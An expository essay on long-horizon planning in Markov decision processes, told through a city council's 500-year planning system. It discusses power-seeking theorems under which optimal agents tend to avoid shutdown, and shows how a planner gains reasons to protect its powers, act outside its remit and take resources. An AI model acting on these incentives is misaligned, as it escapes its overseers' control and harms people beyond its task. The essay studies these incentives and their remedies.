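With the same odds as before (each year a 10 per cent chance of shutting if open and a 30 per cent chance of opening if shut), the port has a gain of 0.75. The bias is 0.625 if it starts open and −1.875 if it starts shut, so starting open is worth 2.5 extra open years. Ortner (2024), in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, expresses the bias through the average time it takes to get from one state to another, which makes this figure easy to check. A shut port takes 3.33 years on average to open, and in each of those years it earns 0.75 less than the long-run average, for a total loss of 2.5.

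Over 10 years, a port that starts open is open for an average of about 8.1 years, and one that starts shut for about 5.6. Over 500 years, the averages are about 375.6 and 373.1. Starting open adds about 2.5 years in both cases, but over 500 years that is less than 1 per cent of the total time open.

A planner that maximizes only its long-run average reward is indifferent to any loss that ends. In *Bias Optimality*, Lewis and Puterman give the example of a warehouse manager who could follow any ordering policy for a finite time, then switch to one of the best policies, and still achieve the best possible average cost. In another of their examples, a decision-maker chooses a first reward of 100 or 1 and then earns 1 per step forever, so the average is 1 either way. They recommend using the bias to choose between policies with the same long-run average, since any sensible person would take the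 100.

In some systems, the total reward over T steps minus T times the average reward (the gain) never settles to a constant bias. If rewards alternate between 2 and 0, for example, this remainder alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Schweitzer and Federgruen, in *The asymptotic behaviour of undiscounted value iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, work out when the remainder settles under the best policies.

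### One recurring set or several

A recurrent class is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) calls an MDP unichain if every policy leads to only one such class, and multichain if at least one policy has more than one. In a unichain problem, a policy's gain is the same from every starting state, so early events matter only through the bias.

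If there are several classes, the long-run average depends on which one the system enters. Suppose that the merchants will soon settle for good in either the city or its rival. With their taxes, the city can afford enough dredging to keep its port open 75 per cent of the time, but without them only 25 per cent. Over 500 years, the port would be open for about 375 years in the first case and about 125 in the second. That difference of about 250 years is a hundred times as large as the 2.5 years that depend on whether the port is open today. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general result that, under a fixed policy, the average reward in any one history converges to the mean reward of the class that the system eventually enters.

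Several stable states do not by themselves produce this gap, because the planner may be able to move between them. If the council does nothing, the merchants stay wherever they are, so the policy of doing nothing has two recurrent classes. But suppose another policy can win them back from the rival in about 20 years. The best achievable average is then the same from either start. If the council loses the merchants, it gives up about 10 open years, plus the price of the campaign, whether the horizon is 100 years or 10,000. Zurek and Chen call an MDP "weakly communicating" if the planner can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy.

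Chance can also undo the choice. Suppose the merchants have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of moving to the other port, whatever the council does. Strictly speaking, there is then only one recurrent class, and the merchants' first choice matters only through the bias, but this bias is very large. Starting with the merchants is worth about 158 extra open years over the first 500 years, and the advantage never exceeds 250 however long the horizon.

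A planner may not know which of these cases it faces. *Optimal Nudging* points out that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is not trivial, even with a complete description of it. The planner may also be unable to find out by trial and error. Zurek and Chen note that an agent that learns from experience may get stuck in a closed set of states with low rewards, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) adds that a single history need not provide data about all the parts of the system that matter. The council has only one history, because it cannot start again from another state as a researcher with a simulator can.

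### A choice between 1 a step and 2 a step

Suppose a planner can keep an arrangement that earns 1 per step forever, or replace it and earn nothing for ten steps, then 2 per step after that.

| Horizon in steps | Total from keeping | Total from replacing | Loss from the delay, as a share of earning 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 10% |
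| 500 | 500 | 980 | 2% |

Keeping the arrangement has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. Replacing it has a gain of 2 and a bias of −20, which arises because the planner earns 2 less than the eventual average in each of the first ten steps. Over a horizon of T steps, keeping the arrangement earns T in total, and replacing it earns 2T − 20 if T is at least 10. Replacing it therefore earns more if the horizon is longer than 20 steps.

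With a discount factor γ and no end date, keeping is worth 1/(1 − γ) and replacing is worth 2γ<sup>10</sup>/(1 − γ). Replacing is better if γ<sup>10</sup> is more than a half, which requires γ above about 0.933.

Above that threshold, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 makes the same choice as one with 0.999999. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every MDP with a finite number of states and actions has a threshold above which any policy that is best for one discount factor is also best for all those closer to 1. This counts against the widening argument, because beyond some horizon, looking further ahead no longer changes what the planner does. But the threshold may be very high. If the replacement took 1,000 steps instead of ten, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9993. The proof also assumes that the states and their probabilities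 are fixed, and over 500 years a harbour silting up can change both.

A longer horizon makes a delay matter less to a planner, but it has much less effect on whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose the replacement might fail and leave the planner with no further reward. At 100 steps, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is at least 56 per cent. At 500 steps the threshold falls to 51 per cent, and no horizon brings it below 50. A planner with a long horizon will therefore accept a long wait to reach a better final set, but it still has good reason to avoid the risk of ending up in a worse one.

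### Why larger sets of outcomes attract more goals

These examples assume we know what the planner wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what we can predict about an agent's choices when we don't know its goals. It fixes the states and actions, varies the rewards, and examines which actions are best under most possible reward functions.

In a small version of their case, an agent chooses between a left-hand door to a room with one place to stay and a right-hand door to a room with two, and it can never leave the room it enters. If the three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. An agent that maximises its long-run average goes wherever the 3 is, which is on the right in four of the six cases. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the reward just inside each door. If we know nothing about those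 rewards, it is equally likely to go either way, so the preference for the larger room comes from the long horizon.

To prove this, we take any assignment in which the left-hand room has the best place, and exchange that place's reward with the reward of one particular place on the right. The best place is now on the right. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the right as favour the left.

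Turner and colleagues generalise this with recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. One set of distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every distribution in the second set into a member of the first. Their main theorem applies when one set contains a copy of the other and neither shares a state with any distribution outside the two sets that could be best. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. It follows that agents that maximise average reward tend not to stay for ever in any given state, so if being shut down is such a state, they tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though few resemble the game's own score.

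Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from it:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can obtain from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

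They also show that if two states can each reach the other in one step, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.998, that is at most 0.002. A patient agent therefore gains or loses almost no power through a step it can undo in one move, and nearly all the differences in power come from steps it cannot quickly reverse.

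### What the theorems leave open

The main theorem is about agents that maximise long-run average reward, the case in which γ equals 1. Turner and colleagues show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They leave to future work the relationship between the probability that an action is best at 1 and the same probability just below 1. The Blackwell threshold partly connects the two, because for any given reward function an agent with γ below 1 but close enough to it also maximises the average, though how close γ must be depends on the reward function. Another of their theorems covers every discount factor, but the symmetry it needs is harder to find in real environments.

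The action that gains the most power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet with random rewards the second is the better choice two times out of three. They call seeking power in such cases a detour.

The symmetry condition is also demanding. Irregular randomness can break it, because a copy must have exactly the same probabilities. The researchers also warn that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies. They expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they have not proved this about any future AI.

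Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems give little support to fears of an AI takeover. He points out that a tendency to avoid shutdown is much weaker than a tendency to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Having more power in Turner and colleagues' sense only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which could be to help people or save the whales.

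Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the rest of the world has three, it contains the best place in 97 per cent of the possible arrangements of unequal rewards. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would then choose to go there. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer but notes that it abandons the counting argument, because we could then infer little about the agent's preferences from the number of states. The objection seems right, because the number of final outcomes depends partly on how finely someone describes them, and an agent with a goal about one city would treat a great many of them as equal.

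Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values may not show how it is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

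Later work has relaxed the assumption that agents behave optimally. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies arise in a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. A further result assumes that a trained agent acquires some goal consistent with its training, which *The Veto Variable* notes replaces one idealisation with another. It also reports Turner's caution that trained policies do not optimise reward, and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

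Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. He notes that the earlier theorems make fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments, for example that the agent adds up separate rewards from each step. His own model allows any ranking of final outcomes and requires only that the agent maximises its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values the outcomes. But he also proves that, in many situations, no suitable measure of power can rank an agent's options unless we know something about what it wants. A choice between money and allies might be an example. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the kind of power at stake in a contest over permanent global rules.

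### What this means for the footprint

The council has specified its system's goal, so predicting what the system will prioritize doesn't require counting reward functions. Its priorities depend on whether the possible final sets differ in how well they serve the goal, and whether the system can change the odds of reaching each one. If the merchants' choice of port is still open, a long-term planner has fewer details to track, because today's storms and the current state of the dredging equipment affect only the bias. It also has much more reason to track whatever determines where the merchants go.

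Suppose the system can raise the chance that the merchants settle in the city by one percentage point by giving up 2.5 open years. The benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 open years for each year of the horizon, so it equals the loss at a horizon of 500 years. A planner with a 50-year horizon would need to raise the chance by ten percentage points to justify the same loss. As the horizon grows, smaller influences on the merchants' choice become worth pursuing, and some of them may lie far from the harbour, in a trade treaty or a foreign election.

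This reason to intervene disappears if the port would be open equally often in either case, or if the system could not change the merchants' minds. It is much weaker if a later planner could easily reverse the result. All these figures also hold only if a good year can make up for a bad one, which is not true of a goal that fails after a single lapse.

An MDP also comes with a complete list of states, so its planner can calculate in advance which decisions are hard to reverse, but the council's system would have to find those decisions without such a list. Before the merchants settle, it may not know whether the decisive event will be a change in port fees, a war or a quarrel between two shipping families, so it would have to watch all three. If the council had allowed it to deal only with dredging, most of the difference between 375 open years and 125 would have depended on events outside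 its remit.

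## Goals that match a stable state and goals that must be held against one

The council could ask for many different things in year 500. Fading makes some much easier to plan for, but it makes others harder or has no effect on them.

### Five versions of the council's request

Suppose the council only wants the city to have more than a million residents in year 500, and the region can support 1.2 million. The population will drift to a level that meets the goal whether or not anyone plans for it. The effects of most floods and recessions will fade by then, so the goal doesn't depend on them. It still depends on the slow variables, the institutions behind the city's recovery, and any catastrophe that would prevent that recovery.

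If the council wants the city, rather than its rival along the coast, to have the trade in year 500, only one of the two stable results meets its goal. As in the ports model, small differences grow until the merchants have settled in the city, so fading shrinks the footprint only after that.

Now suppose the harbour has silted up until the region can support only 950,000 people, and the council still wants a million. The system has to keep bringing people in. Fading still removes the effects of old floods, but it removes the effects of the system's work just as fast. If a tenth of any gap closes each year, less than 1 per cent of the effect of the first year's relocation grants remains after 50 years. Success in year 500 depends on what the system does in the last few decades. For that it must still have its budget, its legal powers and its instructions, so anything in the previous 450 years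 that could permanently take these away is part of the footprint. This gives the system a reason to protect itself that it would not have if the city stayed at a million without help.

The council might instead want to maximise resident-years over the whole period, counting one for each resident in each year. A flood that drives out 100,000 people then reduces the total by about a million resident-years before the city recovers (100,000/0.1), and the recovery does not restore them. A flood in year 400 reduces the total as much as one in year 40, so the number of events that affect the total grows with the horizon. Each event matters less in proportion, though, and in the model with yearly shocks the total typically varies by about 1 per cent over 50 years and 0.4 per cent over 500. A council that would be satisfied with 590 million resident-years out of an expected 600 million could ignore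 nearly all of these events, but a system that maximises the total has a reason to prevent every flood.

Fading helps least with a goal about particular people. Suppose the council wants the residents in year 500 to be the same individuals who would have lived there if a flood in year 3 had never happened. The flood changes who is born, and nothing reverses that, so the goal depends on almost everything. The system could not even find out who the right people were. Some other fine details can be restored after damage. For example, a few archives can recover the exact wording of the city's charter by comparing their copies.

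### What happens when the effort stops

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) make a similar distinction for managing the Earth's climate and ecosystems in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*. They picture humanity in a boat on a river with sunny parts, which are desirable, and dark parts, which are not. The boat stays in the sun without rowing in a "shelter", but in a "backwater" someone must row for ever to keep it there, and no shelter is within reach. Their example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail but have changed the ecosystem irreversibly, so they can never stop.

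In a "lake", which lies between these two, the people in the boat can row for ever and stay in the sun, or they can row through the dark to a shelter and then rest. The council might face this choice if dredging would restore the harbour but close the port for three years, during which the population would fall to 970,000. If the goal is only about year 500, the system should dredge. If the population must never fall below a million, the council has ruled out the only route to a shelter, and the system will have to attract people for 500 years. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, add that some lakes have a deadline, as the harbour would if silt might block the dredgers' way in after year 40.

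Kittel and colleagues take an exact definition from viability theory, a branch of control theory. The viability kernel of a set of desirable states contains every state from which some course of action keeps the system in the set forever. A state belongs to a shelter if the system would stay in the set forever without any action. If the grants stopped when the city had a million residents and the region could support 950,000, the city would lose nearly 5,000 residents in the first year and half of the extra 50,000 in about seven years. Heitzig and colleagues allow for tiny random disturbances but not for large ones, so the safety of a real shelter depends on the largest shock it could plausibly face.

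### The cost of holding

The effort needed to hold a system away from its attractor follows from the simplest restoring force, with an added term u for the system's own push:

dx/dt = −k(x − x∗) + u

The population stays constant if u = k(x − x∗). If k is 0.1 per year and the target is 5 units above the attractor, u is 0.5 units per year. If a unit is 10,000 people, the system has to bring in 5,000 extra people every year indefinitely.

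Suppose it could instead move the attractor up to the target, for example by dredging the harbour, with a one-time effort of 50 units. Holding the population for T years takes 0.5T units, so moving the attractor takes less effort for any horizon beyond 100 years. A system with a 50-year goal would use 25 units to hold the population and leave the harbour alone. With a 500-year goal, holding would take 250 units, five times as much as dredging. These numbers are illustrative, and the 100-year threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

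| Assumption | Yearly effort to hold | Horizon beyond which moving the attractor is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 100 years |
| Restoring rate of 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,000 years |
| Restoring rate of 0.5 | 2.5 | 20 years |
| Moving the attractor costs 20 | 0.5 | 40 years |
| Moving the attractor costs 80 | 0.5 | 160 years |
| The attempt has an even chance of failing | 0.5 | 200 years |
| The harbour silts up again after 80 years | 0.5 | none |

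If the one-off cost is equally likely to be 20 or 80, a system that doesn't know which and decides by the average still breaks even at 100 years. At that horizon, a survey that revealed the true figure would reduce the expected cost from 50 to 35. With a horizon below 40 years or above 160, the survey would be worthless because its result could not change the decision. A failed attempt can also do harm. If it lowered the attractor by another 5 units, holding would then cost 1 unit a year, and an attempt with an even chance of failing would not be worthwhile at any horizon.

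The restoring rate may also vary. If k is 0.05 in half the years and 0.15 in the other half, the average effort is still 0.5. But if each further family needs a larger grant, and the cost therefore rises with the square of the effort, the average cost increases by a quarter and the break-even horizon falls to 80 years. A limit on the yearly effort matters even more. A system that can supply at most 0.6 units has enough capacity on average, but a year when k is 0.15 requires 0.75. The population falls by nearly 1,500 in such a year, which already counts as failure if the council allows no lapses.

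Physicists have found a similar pattern in very small systems, such as the proteins in a cell. Left alone, such a system relaxes to thermal equilibrium. *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) calculates the least energy per unit of time needed to hold it in some other state. This minimum rises with the distance from equilibrium and with the speed at which the system would relax. It also rises with the reliability required. If the system may be out of its target state for only a small fraction ε of the time, the minimum is roughly proportional to −ln ε, so reducing ε from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 roughly doubles it. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extends the result to several kinds of control.

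Changing the energies of the states would make the target the new equilibrium. Horowitz and colleagues point out that this takes energy only once, after which the system stays in place without any more. They add that cells often keep using chemical fuel instead, to power molecules that stop proteins from clumping together. These limits apply to energy use, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of relocation grants, but they show that the choice between acting repeatedly and acting once does not depend on the invented numbers.

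A longer horizon can therefore change both what a planner does and how long it keeps doing it. The 50-year system hands out grants within the city every year. The 500-year system has a reason to change whatever determines the attractor, which might be the harbour, the course of the river or the country's migration law. If it succeeds, it has much less to maintain afterwards, but making the change may require it to act well outside the city.

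### Correcting disturbances without predicting them

A system can hold the population in place by counting the residents and offering more grants whenever the number falls, without predicting the next flood. Engineers call this feedback. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a water bath with a thermostat that keeps it between 36 and 37 degrees Celsius. The thermostat responds the same way whether a cold draught, cold water or a cold object has lowered the temperature.

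Suppose that for every 10,000 people the city is short of a million, the grants bring in 9,000 people a year. They act as a second restoring force of 0.9, alongside the force of 0.1 that pulls the population towards 950,000. The effect of a shock now halves in about eight months instead of seven years. The two forces balance at 995,000, so to reach a million the system must also keep raising the grants for as long as the population is too low. It can do this without learning why people leave or how many people the region could support.

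Feedback greatly reduces what the system has to forecast, but it adds other things to the footprint. The system needs a sensor, here an accurate count of residents, so its success depends on whoever takes the census. It also needs actuators, or ways to change the outcome, such as money, empty flats and permission to hand out grants. And it has to act in time. With the figures above, if the grants respond to a count more than about 1.9 years old, the corrections come too late and the population swings further and further above and below its target.

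Ashby observes that a good regulator blocks information about disturbances. If two water baths go through the same day, the temperature record of the better-regulated one gives no clue to what happened. So if a system holds a city's population at a million, the population figures could look just like those of a city that stays at a million by itself. Floods and recessions would instead show up as years of high spending in the system's accounts.

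Ashby compares two ways of blocking disturbances to a tortoise and a fencer without armour. The tortoise's shell stops many kinds of blow without responding to any of them, whereas the fencer has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with a suitable parry. A city with a strong restoring force is like the tortoise, and a system that holds a city against such a force is like the fencer.

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose that nine kinds of trouble can strike the city, that the system has three possible responses, and that under any one response different troubles lead to different results. To get the same result from three troubles, the system must use a different response for each. It has to reuse a response for the fourth, which therefore leads to a different result. Nine troubles and three responses thus produce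 at least three results. If V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and results, then

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>

To guarantee a single result, the system would need nine responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, also subtracts a term K for buffering, the variety that passive protection absorbs. If empty flats and falling rents reduce the nine troubles to three distinguishable effects, three responses can be enough. A restoring force that pulls towards the target therefore reduces the variety the system itself has to supply.

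Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is "a limited tautology" and can lead designers to overlook good controllers. His objection has merit, because the proof assumes that one response never gives the same result for two different disturbances, and many useful responses do give the same result. A five-metre flood wall, for example, keeps the streets dry in every surge below five metres. The law is still useful for judging a proposal to restrict a system. If the council allows the system only three responses, something else has to absorb the remaining variety in the disturbances, or the results will vary.

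### Holding a system at a tipping point

Some targets are hard to hold even though they take almost no effort when nothing disturbs them. Suppose the council has promised its rival that each port will keep half the trade. An even split is the unstable point between the two stable states, so the system doesn't need to act while the split is exact, but any imbalance grows if left alone. If the system's largest possible push is 0.1 in the units of the ports model, it can restore an even split only while the imbalance is below about 0.1. A shock that pushes the imbalance past this limit is more likely over a longer horizon.

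In *Respect the Unstable*, an article based on a lecture to control engineers, Stein (2003) explains that feedback makes unstable systems only locally stable, so they cannot recover from a large enough disturbance, and a failure of the controller is dangerous in itself. He also explains why a long stick is easier to balance on your hand than a short one. A small lean grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. The lean doubles in about 0.22 seconds for a one-metre stick and in about 0.07 seconds for a ten-centimetre stick, which is too fast for a human hand to correct.

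Better design cannot remove all the difficulty. Stein describes Hendrik Bode's conservation law, under which a feedback loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. On a logarithmic scale, the average deterioration equals the average improvement if the system is stable and exceeds it if the system is unstable. A system that smoothed out slow swings in trade could therefore make faster ones worse.

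### Few causes, but far away

A goal that depends on fewer things can be harder to confine. Suppose the city's population in year 500 depends only on the depth of the harbour, the country's migration law and the country's electricity supply. A planner with a one-year goal might have dozens of things to consider, but nearly all of them are in the city. The 500-year planner has only three, but two of them affect the whole country. If the council wants to confine the system to municipal business, it should care more about where these things are than how many there are.

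Research on complexity at different scales gives a reason to expect this combination. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues that a system can deflect small-scale disturbances without a specific response to each, as a surface deflects raindrops, but has to respond to large-scale ones at a matching scale. A coarser description of the surroundings may then be enough, so the 500-year planner could manage with a simple model of the world and still need very powerful means of changing it. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) generalises Ashby's law so that a regulator needs enough variety at every relevant scale. It also describes a trade-off between scales. For example, a thousand clerks working independently can deal with a thousand different household problems, but to build a sea wall they have to act together, so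 they cannot each do something different.

A planner may also act on things that its goal does not mention. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, some of which the agent cares about. In its example, each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X (disorder), and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose a region the agent is indifferent to has ten bits, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere. Every best strategy then burns at least nine of those ten bits. The council's system likewise has reason to use any land, money and electricity that it could put towards the city, even if its goal is only about the city's population.

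Other agents may want the same few things. If the rival port has its own planner, both planners may need the national dredging budget. Unlike the weather, a rival can see what the system has done and try something else. The system then needs a response to each of the rival's possible moves, so even a goal that depends on a single budget could require many different responses.

But a long list of distant causes doesn't always make confinement harder. The temperature of Ashby's water bath depends on the weather, the people who open the door and much else, yet the thermostat acts only on the water. Similarly, if foreign wars and droughts affect the city only through the number of people who arrive and leave, the system can respond to that number without intervening in the wars and droughts. This works if the local response is strong enough and continues to take fewer resources than changing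 the cause. As the holding-cost example shows, changing the cause can take fewer resources over a long horizon. A planner that would heat the water for 50 years might prefer to change the weather if it had to maintain the temperature for 500 years.

### Goals that the existing order already serves

The case for widening is much weaker when the world already tends towards the outcome the council wants. Suppose again that the region supports 1.2 million people and the goal concerns only year 500. If the one serious threat is a catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the city has about a 99.5 per cent chance of success with no help from the system. The city's own restoring forces are the main reason that chance is so high, and a system that interfered with them could easily make things worse.

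The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares allows for this case. They prove that an agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to if, among other conditions, those resources allow a better outcome than it could reach without them. If every bit the agent cares about is already a 1, it gains nothing by burning the others. But they also prove that when an agent can gain resources without a lasting loss, at least one of its best strategies takes them. An agent whose goal is already complete therefore has no reason either to take the resources or to leave them alone.

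Unlike their agent, a real system would not know exactly what its actions will do. If it aims to make success as likely as possible, it would prefer a 99.6 per cent chance to a 99.5 per cent one, and it might turn to another country's dams or laboratories for the extra tenth of a point. One remedy is to ask only for a good enough chance, such as 99 per cent, which the city already has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. They doubt that it is safe by itself, because building a powerful new agent to pursue the goal would also be good enough.

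The council could also penalise interference by counting any action outside the city as a loss equal to 1 per cent of the value of success. The system would then act outside only if doing so raised the chance of success by more than one percentage point. When the chance is already 99.5 per cent, it can rise by at most half a point, so the system would not act. The restriction holds because the city is doing well. If the harbour silted up and the chance fell to 60 per cent, the same rule would permit a great deal of interference abroad.
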